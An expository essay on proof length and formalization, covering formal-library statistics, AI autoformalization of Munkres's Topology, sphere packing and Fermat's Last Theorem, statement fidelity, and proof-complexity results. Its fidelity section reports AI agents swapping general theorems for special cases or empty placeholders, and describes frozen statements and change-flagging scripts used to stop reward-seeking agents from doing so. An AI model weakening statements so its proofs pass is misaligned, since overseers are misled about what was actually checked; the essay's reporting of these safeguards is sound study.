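In April 2015, the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle developments by the system's users, held 215 articles with 1,018,800 non-empty lines. Blanchette and colleagues found that 58% of the lines were proofs, 19% were statements of lemmas and theorems, and 8% were definitions. The rest includes comments. They also cite Wiedijk's earlier figures for the libraries that come with four proof assistants. Proofs made up 50% of the library in Isabelle, 60% in Coq, 62% in HOL Light and 84% in Mizar.

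These shares roughly limit how much automation can shorten the Archive. Even if it eliminated every proof, 42% of the lines would remain, and the collection would be only about 2.4 times shorter. Shortening it further would require removing statements too. This is possible to some extent, because many lemmas exist only to break a proof into pieces that the automation can handle, as in Bernstein's first attempts.

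The Archive also shows how unevenly people share background. Of the 215 articles, 106 neither used another article nor served as the basis for one. Other articles imported the most popular article only nine times, although its author had designed it for reuse. They imported the most popular theory that comes with Isabelle 20 times. Background is shared widely when someone maintains it in a common library. About two thirds of the articles were on computer science, so mathematics may differ. Still, the invented example with 100 proofs on one foundation assumes much more sharing than most of these articles achieved.

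### Translating back

A person who wants to read a formal proof needs it translated back into ordinary mathematical language. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, observes that if formalizing a proof makes it 10 to 20 times longer, this translation should drop at least 90% of the formal text. Undoing an expansion ratio of r means dropping 1 − 1/r of the text, which is 75% for a ratio of 4 and 95% for a ratio of 20.

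Some of the material is safe to drop because a program can restore it. Ranta's translation system, Informath, reads formal text in Dedukti, a minimal language to which several proof assistants can export. In Dedukti, an equation includes the two objects and their type. The English sentence "a is equal to b" leaves out the type, which a type checker can usually recover. Informath can also merge "x is even or x is odd" into "x is even or odd" without changing the meaning.

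Other material is there only for the checker. Ranta's project translated a textbook on homotopy type theory, starting from a version in the proof assistant Agda. The automatic converter to Dedukti had to spell out so much technical information that Ranta chose to convert the text by hand.

Leaving out steps of an argument is harder, and Ranta describes the treatment of proofs in Informath as largely work in progress. To get Landau's two sentences back from the ten Automath lines, a program would have to drop t1, t4, t5 and t7 and keep t6. The reader would then have to get from y + 1 > y to "y + 1 lies outside M" without help. A mathematician can be expected to do this, but a beginner might need t4 and t5 as well. A proof checker can verify a formalization, but Ranta notes that no automatic check exists for the translation back into ordinary language.

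## Length, cost and fidelity when AI does the translating

Wiedijk suspected that people formalize only texts whose growth they will tolerate. AI systems have loosened that limit. Since late 2025 they have rewritten a whole part of a textbook and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for proof assistants, which researchers call autoformalization. The formal texts are very long, but they took days or weeks to produce instead of years. Whether the formal text still expresses the same mathematics is now a more pressing question than it was when the translator was a mathematician who understood the original.

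### One textbook in two proof assistants

The general topology part of James Munkres's textbook *Topology*, which covers continuity and related properties of abstract spaces, is 241 pages long. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how an AI agent began translating it in November 2025 for Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant with a small library. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports a translation of the same pages into Isabelle. In both projects, AI systems wrote all the formal text, and a script repeated one standing instruction whenever they stopped.

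| Version | Date of count | Lines | Lines per page | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megalodon | 4 January 2026 | 160,000 | 664 | unfinished |
| Megalodon | 18 February 2026 | over 350,000 | over 1,450 | unfinished |
| Isabelle | 3 April 2026 | 85,472 | 355 | complete |

Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban give the February count in *Agent Hunt*. They also give about 406,000 lines for the same version after standardizing the layout, which would make 1,685 lines a page. By either count, the complete Isabelle text is less than a quarter as long as the unfinished Megalodon one. Bryant and colleagues put their Isabelle text at roughly half the length of the Megalodon one, but they compared it with the 130,000 lines the Megalodon agent had written in two weeks around New Year. The book's LaTeX source has 7,956 lines, so the expansion ratio in lines is about 11 for Isabelle and at least 44 for Megalodon.

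Part of the gap comes from the libraries. Isabelle's agents could rely on an existing theory of the real numbers, metric spaces and much of analysis, while the Megalodon agent had basic set theory and a construction of the reals. Isabelle also has more automation. Its Sledgehammer tool selects relevant theorems, sends the problem to outside provers and turns their answer into a proof that Isabelle can check. Megalodon's equivalent doesn't select theorems or turn the provers' answers into Megalodon proofs, so the language model had to write out the detailed steps itself. The Megalodon text also covers exercises, which the Isabelle project largely avoided. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, since the Isabelle project also switched to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, for its second half.

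In that second half, a typical step was no larger than the automated tool Sledgehammer could prove in ten seconds. The agent first wrote a proof as a chain of intermediate claims, each marked "sorry", Isabelle's word for a step that still lacks a proof. Sledgehammer then spent up to ten seconds on each claim. If it found a proof, the agent inserted it. Otherwise, the agent split the claim into smaller ones and tried again.

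For single theorems the gap depends on what one counts.

| Theorem | Isabelle, its own proof | Isabelle, whole section of the book | Megalodon, its own proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn lemma | 287 | 3,126 | 2,964 |
| Urysohn metrization theorem | 1,196 | 3,373 | 2,174 |
| Tietze extension theorem | 324 | 3,597 | 10,369 |

The Isabelle agents put most of their reasoning into helper lemmas. Of the 806 results they proved, 611 have no numbered counterpart in the book. Megalodon's proof of the Urysohn lemma therefore looks ten times as long as Isabelle's if only the theorem's own proof is counted, but the two are about equal over the whole section. The section counts somewhat overstate Isabelle's relative length, because Megalodon's column omits lemmas that its proofs cite. Its Tietze proof, for example, cites 106 other theorems.

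The Tietze proof is so long partly because the agent pursued an approach it later abandoned. Munkres builds the required function as an infinite sum, which takes facts about complete metric spaces that the book introduces only eight sections later. Because of this order, the agent wrote out the terms of the sum one at a time, up to the twelfth, instead of proving those facts first. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours. The agent then proved the missing facts, but Urban left about 6,000 unneeded lines in the final text.

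Two Isabelle proofs of the metrization theorem also suggest how much an existing library can shorten a proof. Mulligan and Paulson had Claude Opus 4.6 write one, following Munkres, in 275 lines. The other, which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote during the first half of the textbook project, takes 1,196. The shorter proof uses Isabelle's existing theory of topological spaces. The agents in the textbook project had defined topological spaces afresh, in a way that stays closer to Munkres but makes it hard to use Isabelle's own theorems about them. Both proofs used the same kernel and automation, so the fourfold difference comes from the definitions, the model and the care that went into each proof.

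### Sphere packing before and after clean-up

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions is to centre them on the points of a pattern called the E₈ lattice. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and an AI system formalized the result in Lean. The human team started in March 2024 and had about 20,000 lines and a detailed blueprint when Gauss, a system built by Math, Inc., took over. In February 2026 Gauss finished the proof in five days and brought the project to about 80,000 lines. Later compression cut it to 60,000.

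The clean-up removed a quarter of the total. If all of the deleted lines were Gauss's, it removed a third of what Gauss had added. Hariharan and colleagues say that generating the proof was easier than this first round of cleaning, and the cleaning was still going on when they wrote. Gauss repeated similar passages where a person would have written a reusable lemma. It proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of theorems already in Lean's library. It also formalized a general theorem about modular forms, the functions at the centre of Viazovska's proof, though the packing result does not strictly need that theorem.

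Nobody has compressed the Isabelle version of Munkres in this way, but Bryant and colleagues found three separate definitions of "countable" in it, and proofs that a single short command could replace. They estimate that an expert would need days rather than weeks to tidy it up. Line counts are therefore a looser upper bound on the length needed for AI-written proofs than for proofs by people, who tend to shorten as they go. Still, a reduction of a quarter or a third leaves most of the length.

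### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026 a team of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved it in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the result is 13 million lines long, over five times the length of mathlib. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems along the way, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, this was the last theorem to be formalized from Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges.

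Andrew Wiles's original proof, including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, is 129 pages long. The agents followed a simplified account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, which is 154 pages long. Their 13 million lines come to about 84,000 for each page of that account, almost 60 times the February figure for Munkres in Megalodon.

Very little of that can be growth in the argument itself. Some of it is boilerplate and copied text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, reports 10.5 million lines without the boilerplate, a standard preamble that software added to each file. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, because the agents proved each theorem in isolation. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Without the boilerplate and the copies, roughly 8 million lines remain.

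Most of those 8 million are background, the F in the formula F + rN. Wiles could cite theorems by Mazur, by Ribet, and by Langlands and Tunnell, but the agents had to prove the cases they needed. Mazur's 1977 paper alone is as long as the account the agents were following, and Ribet's adds another 46 pages. Those papers use objects that mathlib did not yet have, such as the Jacobians of modular curves, so the agents had to construct those objects too.

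Background probably makes up more than nine tenths of the text that isn't repetition. The FormaTheoria translation of the first odd-order book took about 1,450 lines of Lean a page. At that rate, the 154 pages would take some 223,000 lines, which is under 3% of the 8 million. At three times the rate, they would still take only about 8%. This rough estimate assumes that this argument grows about as much per page as finite group theory does, which nobody has measured.

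Buzzard had been leading a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem since 2024. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he compares its first phase to formalizing the papers of Wiles and Taylor "but not formalizing the references". The project is funded to September 2029, and for now it assumes deep results known by the late 1980s. Its planners had left out most of F because of the labour involved. Anthropic's agents wrote F in less than two weeks.

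It is less clear whether anyone will have to write that background again. A large F adds little per theorem only if later proofs can share it. Claude's own assessment, quoted by Anthropic, is that the files would fail most of mathlib's entry rules and that the named theorems are proved only in the restricted forms Fermat's theorem required. Moving the project to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files. Buzzard was more hopeful about reuse, and told Anthropic that such texts are "now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported a large coordinated effort but warned that formalizing everything as fast as possible would more likely do lasting damage than good.

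### Time, money and human help

| Project | Source | Lines | Time | Money or computation | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munkres, general topology, Isabelle | 241 pages | 85,472 | 24 active days | about $160 paid | instructions, 129 manual messages in the second half |
| Munkres, general topology, Megalodon | 241 pages | 130,000 of those written by January | two weeks | about $100 paid | instructions, occasional choice of theorem |
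| Munkres, algebraic topology, Megalodon | about 200 pages, unfinished | 102,000 | two and a half days | about $150 paid | rules, checks several times a day |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8, Lean | blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | 60,000 added, before clean-up | five days | not stated | nearly two years of earlier work |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean | 154 pages | 13 million | 11 days | about 6 billion output tokens | the one-line statement, occasional priorities |

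The dollar amounts are shares of monthly subscriptions and understate what the computation would cost at list prices. Bryant and colleagues calculate that the second half of the Isabelle project would have cost $8,895 at those prices, or about $37 for each page of the book. In that period the model wrote 2.66 million tokens and reread 17.2 billion tokens of stored text. Most of the computation therefore went into keeping track of a long project rather than writing.

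At the rates in Wiedijk's old estimate for a standard library, 241 pages of Munkres would become 2.9 megabytes of formal text and take a person about seven years. The agents took 24 active days, although what they wrote is less polished than the library Wiedijk had in mind.

People still contributed a good deal to these projects. In the second half of the Isabelle project, 59 of the 129 manual messages were corrections. The most common one told the model to stop using commands that could search for minutes without success, and another was a complaint that it kept picking easy theorems. Gauss worked from definitions and a plan that specialists had spent two years on. For Fermat's theorem, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the statement to prove, but the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects and took the opening of the argument from the Imperial College blueprint.

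Checking such a text also takes noticeable computing resources. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. A full build on a machine that size takes nearly six hours. That is a modest amount of computing for certainty about a famous theorem, but it would be a heavy burden for an overseer who had to repeat it for every conclusion.

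### How length stopped being the obstacle

Experts had not expected autoformalization to work this soon. When Urban began working on it in 2014, he conservatively estimated that it would take 25 years. He later tried ChatGPT and similar models on a four-page paper about a Ramsey number, a quantity from combinatorics, and found them poor at "deeper and longer work". In late 2025 his colleague Zar Goertzel had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, finish formalizing the same paper in Lean. The formalization took about 13,000 lines, or 3,250 per page. In 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers. Buzzard, who published the piece, added that in 2024 he would probably not have believed this was possible.

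The doubts were reasonable. To take invented numbers, suppose a model gets each theorem right with probability 0.999 and a project needs 29,500 of them. If nothing checks the work, the chance that every theorem is right is 0.999 to the power 29,500, or about 1 in 7 trillion. With a proof checker, the expected number of attempts per theorem is 1/0.999, just over one, because the checker catches each failure and the model can try again. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output, and errors do not accumulate. Real theorems differ enormously in difficulty, but the same reasoning holds at much lower success rates.

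Length did cause trouble when models had to keep track of their own work, which a checker does not help them do. Urban's agent once threw away 9,000 lines of finished work by returning to an old version of the file, and the rules in the longer version of Urban's paper warn it never to do so again. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's theorem, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

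Anthropic solved this by splitting the work. The agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and stores each proof separately. To prove a theorem, an agent needs only the statements of the theorems directly below it in the graph, not their proofs. Excluding boilerplate, theorems average about 360 lines each, although one proof ran to 7,300. An agent can therefore contribute to a text of 13 million lines while reading only a small part of it.

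Splitting also lets many agents work at once. Brown and colleagues had four agents formalize the algebraic topology in the rest of Munkres's book. Each theorem carried a reward in play money, and an agent could reserve a theorem or offer part of its own balance to whichever agent proved a lemma it needed. Together the agents wrote about 39,000 lines a day, while the single agent working on general topology averaged 7,000. Brown and colleagues had not asked for short proofs and suspect that shorter ones exist. The longest finished proof takes 1,999 lines and establishes a fact about infinite cyclic groups that Munkres mentions in passing without proof.

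### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms if the kernel works correctly. In 2026, AI agents were very effective at finding faults in the kernel. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can recheck a proof with independent programs. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. That kernel checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. An independent kernel also accepted every part of the Fermat proof.

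No kernel can check whether a formal statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this error, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easier to prove than the real theorem, and the checker will accept the proof.

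The largest test so far involves the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) belong to papers whose main theorem the code does not state. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were ready. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would wrongly think that Lean had checked the main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the other Lean statements with their papers.

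The comparison can itself be long. Fermat's theorem needs one line, because it mentions only whole numbers. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting theory that mathlib lacks. Axiom, an AI company, has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of those contain definitions that a reader has to understand correctly to know what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the formal statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would most likely make the classification false and therefore unprovable.

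Bryant and colleagues checked their Munkres translation by hand. They compared the definitions, statements and proofs of the first three chapters, about 53,000 lines, with the book and took samples from the rest. They found no false theorems, but they did find statements that differ from the book's:

- A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, but the formal definition never requires its members to be subsets of X. A collection containing {1} can therefore count as a topology on {0}.
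- Theorem 19.1 leaves out the clause that distinguishes the product topology from another one, the box topology.
- Theorem 26.7 covers products of two compact spaces, where Munkres covers any finite number.
- Lemma 23.1 only restates the definition of a connected space. The book's Lemma 23.1 is a different and more useful result.

All 156 numbered results in the book have a formal counterpart with a complete proof, so counting missing proofs would not have revealed any of this. The weak definition of a topology did no harm within the project because the theorems include explicit assumptions that make up for it, but it is a danger to anyone who reuses it without those assumptions.

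Such errors can also benefit the translator. Urban's agent sometimes replaced a general theorem with a special case or an empty placeholder, and he had to instruct it not to. The risk was greater in the bounty project, because its agents earned rewards for finished proofs. Brown and colleagues therefore had one agent write all the statements in advance, checked them repeatedly, and then froze them. A script compared each new version of the file with the last and flagged any change to a statement. However, a statement that was wrong when frozen stays wrong until a person intervenes.

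Anthropic's agents checked most statements before trying to prove them, mainly to avoid wasted work. One agent approved a lemma because it had cancelled a factor on the wrong side of an equation, and another agent objected. Such mistakes could not have made the final theorem false or changed its meaning. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file, and the same build derives mathlib's version of the theorem from it. Only the definitions in the final statement matter for that comparison, so the thousands of intermediate statements can be narrow, oddly named or unlike anything in the literature.

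### Whether the formal steps follow the original

Which proof the checker accepted matters to a reader who wants to know whether a particular argument is sound, and not just whether the theorem is true. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a year to repair it. If someone had formalized a different proof that summer, the checker would have confirmed the theorem and revealed nothing about the gap. Similarly, a formal proof that an AI system finds after reaching a conclusion can justify the conclusion without showing how the system reached it.

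There is less evidence on how closely AI-translated proofs follow their sources than on how faithfully AI translates statements. The sphere-packing blueprint already departed from Viazovska's paper by using a later proof of two key inequalities. Hariharan and colleagues said they were still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the blueprint because there was so much code. Even matching the parts of two proofs is laborious when the formal version has many times more parts, as it does for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

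Mathematicians often cite a 1978 paper by Mazur for one step of the Fermat proof. The agents' proof of that step instead used the argument of Mazur's 1977 paper, which avoids a technique the later paper depends on. Lean reported no error because both arguments are valid. One of the agents noticed the difference about five hours after they had proved the step, when a human reviewer's remark led it to read back through the finished statements.

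Labels in the text are of limited help. The Isabelle agents marked every definition and theorem with its section and line number in Munkres's source, which makes the matching passage easy to find, but the mislabelled Lemma 23.1 has such a mark too. A person still has to read both versions. In the Fermat project, that person must do so without the agents' working notes, which Anthropic removed before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. This left about half a million helper lemmas with machine-made names and no explanation of their purpose.

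## When the growth is modest and when it explodes

The ratios measured so far come from checkers that accept definitions, lemmas, strong axioms and a large set of rules. Logicians have worked out how much proofs grow when a checker no longer accepts one of these. In some cases the proof grows by a constant factor, and in others it becomes too long to write down even with all the matter in the universe.

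### Without definitions

Let d(0) be the letter x, and let d(i + 1) be two copies of d(i) side by side. A checker that accepts names can read d(30) as thirty short definitions, but one that doesn't has to read all 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, letters. The text doubles with each definition because each uses the previous one twice. If each used it only once and added a single letter, d(30) would be 31 letters long.

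Real mathematics contains similar chains. In the 1950s, a group of French mathematicians writing as Nicolas Bourbaki defined the number 1 in a formal language for set theory and suggested that the full definition would take tens of thousands of symbols. Mathias (2002) showed in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* that it actually takes that many symbols, plus more than a trillion links that connect certain symbols.

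Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, traces the explosion to Bourbaki's definition of "there is". Bourbaki have a sign for "some object that satisfies R, if anything does", and "there is an x such that R" abbreviates R with that object in place of x. Each x therefore becomes a copy of the whole formula. If R has n symbols and mentions x k times, the result has n(k + 1) symbols. In one of Mathias's examples, R has 50 symbols, including two x's and five y's. Applying "there is" to x gives 50 × 3 = 150 symbols, including 15 y's, and then applying it to y gives 150 × 16 = 2,400. In the opposite order the result has 3,900 symbols, although the two formulas are trivially equivalent.

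In 1970 Bourbaki replaced the basic sign for an ordered pair with a definition. Solovay (1998) calculated with a program that this lengthens the term for the number 1 from 4.5 × 10¹² symbols, enough to fill more than a million 1,000-page books, to 2.4 × 10⁵⁴.

Mathias gives another definition of 1 in Bourbaki's language that takes only 176 symbols, so neither number is the minimum. This definition describes 1 as a set with a member equal to all the set's members. Unfolding a text shows how long that particular text becomes, and a better choice of definitions may avoid most of the growth.

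Computers avoid the problem by storing a repeated expression once and pointing back to it, so a checker that can follow the pointer in effect still has definitions. When Lean users discussed a file format for exporting proofs, Carneiro (2021) warned that the format had to support such references, or the files could grow exponentially.

### Without lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. The cut rule combines a proof of A with a proof of C that assumes A to give a proof of C. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that a step-by-step procedure can turn any proof with cuts in standard logic into a proof of the same theorem without them. Roughly, the procedure replaces each citation of a lemma with the lemma's proof. If each of thirty lemmas cites the one before it twice, the text doubles thirty times, as it did for d(30).

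Lemmas about other lemmas can save much more than this. Suppose a checker accepts that 0 has some property D, and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. Proving that 2³⁰ has D one number at a time takes about a billion steps. Call x a safe jump if adding x to any number with D gives another number with D. The number 1 is a safe jump. If x is a safe jump, so is 2x, because adding 2x is the same as adding x twice. Thirty uses of this doubling lemma show that 2³⁰ is a safe jump, so adding it to 0, which has D, shows that 2³⁰ has D.

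A second layer builds on the doubling lemma. Call x a safe exponent if multiplying any safe jump by 2ˣ gives a safe jump. By the doubling lemma, 1 is a safe exponent. If x is a safe exponent, so is 2x, because we can multiply by 2ˣ twice. After another thirty steps, 2³⁰ is a safe exponent, so 2 to the power 2³⁰ is a safe jump. Each further layer takes a few dozen steps and adds another exponential to the tower.

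Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 proved that for some theorems, no proof without lemmas (cuts) can avoid this growth. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* describes Orevkov's theorems, numbered by k, which have proofs with cuts of length proportional to k. The length of their shortest proofs without cuts grows faster than 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ, or any other tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of just five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits.

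In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much ordinary formal proofs would grow without their internal lemmas, the intermediate claims that a Lean user states within a proof. Of 143,448 mathlib proofs with at least ten steps, 17% contain such a claim. Of these claims, 74% are used only once, so removing them just moves text. Aryal also looked for repeated passages that a lemma could have replaced, and found that sharing them could halve the length of only about 2% of mathlib's proofs.

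A few mathlib proofs, however, contain hundreds of nested claims and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as long without them. Even 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Aryal could compute these sizes without writing the proofs out because the program stores each distinct piece once and counts how often it would appear. A single one of these proofs would determine the average ratio for the whole library, so that average would be meaningless.

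Removing a lemma can also make a proof shorter. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics, 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their internal claims, compared with 13% in mathlib. Most of the wasted length comes from claims that the proof uses only once.

Aryal also removed the separately stated lemmas within each project. The median project grew about 2.1-fold in mathlib and 2.8-fold in OpenAI's collection. Every other lemma in the library was still available. A checker without any lemmas would have to trace each proof back to the axioms, which would take far more text.

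### With fewer rules

Taking away a rule may cost very little. Suppose that one checker accepts the step from A → B and B → C to A → C, where the arrow means "if … then". A weaker checker has only modus ponens, the step from P and P → Q to Q, and two kinds of axiom:

- P → (Q → P)
- (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

It can still reach A → C from A → B and B → C, in five lines:

1. (B → C) → (A → (B → C)), an axiom of the first kind
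2. A → (B → C), from line 1 and B → C
3. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), an axiom of the second kind
4. (A → B) → (A → C), from lines 2 and 3
5. A → C, from line 4 and A → B

The same five lines work for any A, B and C, so a thousand uses of the missing rule become 5,000 lines. The factor of five stays the same however long the proof is.

In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow turned this observation into a general theorem about Frege systems, which are textbook-style systems for the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a finite list of rules. Any proof in one Frege system can be translated into any other with at most polynomial growth, meaning that the new length is no more than some fixed power of the old one. Translation is harder when the systems have different basic signs. A system without a sign for "A if and only if B" has to mention A and B twice each, so nested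 statements of this form can double in length at each level, as d(i) does. Reckhow avoided this by first rearranging the formulas so that they were not deeply nested. The theorem gives a reason to expect something like de Bruijn's constant factor when two checkers differ only in which small steps they accept.

Resolution, the basis of many automated provers, is much more restrictive. It works only with clauses, which are simple statements or their negations joined by "or". Its single rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The standard example of its limits is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. For each n, this is a statement of propositional logic of length about n³. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. Two years later Samuel Buss gave Frege proofs of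 polynomial length, using formulas that count the pigeons, which clauses are too simple to do compactly.

In 1976 Cook showed that resolution can prove the pigeonhole principle in polynomial length if it can also introduce names for new statements. His proof turns any arrangement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes into one of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and moves whichever pigeon sat in that hole to the hole the last pigeon left. The statement "pigeon i sits in hole j" for the new arrangement then combines three statements about the old one. After n rounds, the statements written out without names contain up to about 3ⁿ of the original ones, but with names each round adds only a modest number of lines.

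A small restriction on the rules for quantifiers, the words "for all" and "there is", can have an even larger effect. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) cites a theorem by Aguilera and Baaz that compares two systems without lemmas, one of which has additional rules for moving quantifiers inside a formula. Without those rules, the shortest proofs can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials.

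### With weaker axioms or a weaker logic

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced an even stronger result, that moving to a more expressive logic can shorten the proofs of infinitely many theorems by more than any computable function (one a program could calculate). In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that adding a single axiom can have the same effect.

Their argument starts with a consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic and a sentence G that T can neither prove nor refute. With G as an extra axiom, "G or S" has a very short proof for every sentence S. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T alone could be. A program could then decide whether T proves "G or S" by calculating the limit and checking every text up to that length. But T proves "G or S" exactly when T with the axiom "not G" proves S, so the program would also decide what follows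 from a consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. Therefore, for any computable limit, some sentence of the form "G or S" has a proof in T but none within that limit, even though the sentence is obvious to a verifier who accepts G.

*Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) discusses a sentence that says it has no proof shorter than N symbols in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, every proof of the sentence from those axioms has at least N symbols, and N could be larger than the number of particles in the universe. For a checker that accepts the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, a proof of a few lines is enough. If a proof shorter than N symbols existed, its existence could be confirmed symbol by symbol in Peano arithmetic, which would then prove both the sentence and its negation.

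These sentences are artificial, since logicians built them to be hard to prove. An example by George Boolos from 1987 looks more like ordinary mathematics. It has five premises:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 has the property D
- if x has D, then x + 1 has D

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The function f grows extremely fast: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s.

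First-order logic, the logic of most textbooks, can make statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. The obvious first-order proof applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, as Ketland recounts in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2025). Since that system allows lemmas, lemmas about numbers cannot shorten the proof to a manageable length. In systems without cuts, the number of steps is on the order of f(5, 5), according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026).

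In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties, Boolos's proof takes a page or two. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Let N be the collection of numbers that have every inductive property. An induction inside another induction shows that if a and b are in N, so is f(a, b). Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too. D is inductive by the last two premises, so the proof shows that f(5, 5) has D without calculating f(5, 5).

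Proof assistants accept this argument without much expansion. In 2007, Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown formalized it in Mizar and Omega at nearly the same level of detail as Boolos's text. Ketland's Isabelle version turns Boolos's two main lemmas into 18 small ones, which Isabelle's automation quickly proves.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, asked whether automated provers could find the argument. The provers failed when they had only the premises. When they also had two definitions, one of "inductive" and one for the statement that f(x, y) has every inductive property, several found the lemmas and completed the proof. In the Isabelle file *Theory Boolos_Curious_Inference_Automated*, the whole proof is one command that refers to the five premises and the two definitions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the definition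 of "inductive" alone is enough, and that the provers then finish in milliseconds.

### Measured sizes of fully detailed proofs

A kernel accepts definitions, lemmas and strong axioms but has no automation. Exported proofs therefore give some idea of how much longer arguments become when a verifier lacks only automation.

| Material | Original form | Exported form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | about 2 million lines of Lean | 112.1 million lines for kernels | about 50 |
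| Matita arithmetic library | 67 KB, compressed | 640 KB in Dedukti, compressed | 9.6 |
| The same library | 67 KB, compressed | 190 KB in Agda, compressed | 2.8 |
| HOL Light's standard library | 5,376 KB of elementary steps, compressed | 16,092 KB in Dedukti, compressed | 3.0 |

The size of the mathlib export comes from Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a website that compares Lean proof checkers. The ratio is rough because the source count dates from 28 October 2025, when mathlib reached that many lines according to *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025), and the library has grown since. Lines in the two kinds of file also hold different amounts of text. The export is 5.9 gigabytes, but Lean's official checker needs only 34 minutes of processor time to check it, and the fastest checker needs 63 seconds.

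The Matita figures come from *Sharing proofs with predicative theories through universe-polymorphic elaboration* (2023). Users of the Matita proof assistant write tactics, which the translation replaces with complete proof terms. The translated material includes proofs of Bertrand's postulate about prime numbers. The Dedukti version is the longest partly because Dedukti requires many annotations. The Agda version also contains complete proof terms but is 70% smaller. If a Matita text is about four times as long as a textbook, the usual figure for formal proofs, the Dedukti version is roughly 40 times as long as the textbook.

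The figures for HOL Light start from files that already list elementary steps, so they show the effect of changing to another simple checker. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) found that such files grow three- to fourfold, close to the 3.0 in the table, which comes from *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024). The later paper also tests a stronger kernel with more built-in rules, which shrinks HOL Light's files to 64% of their former size and cuts the time to check the translation by 38%. One would expect constant factors like these from Cook and Reckhow's theorem, although it covers only propositional logic.

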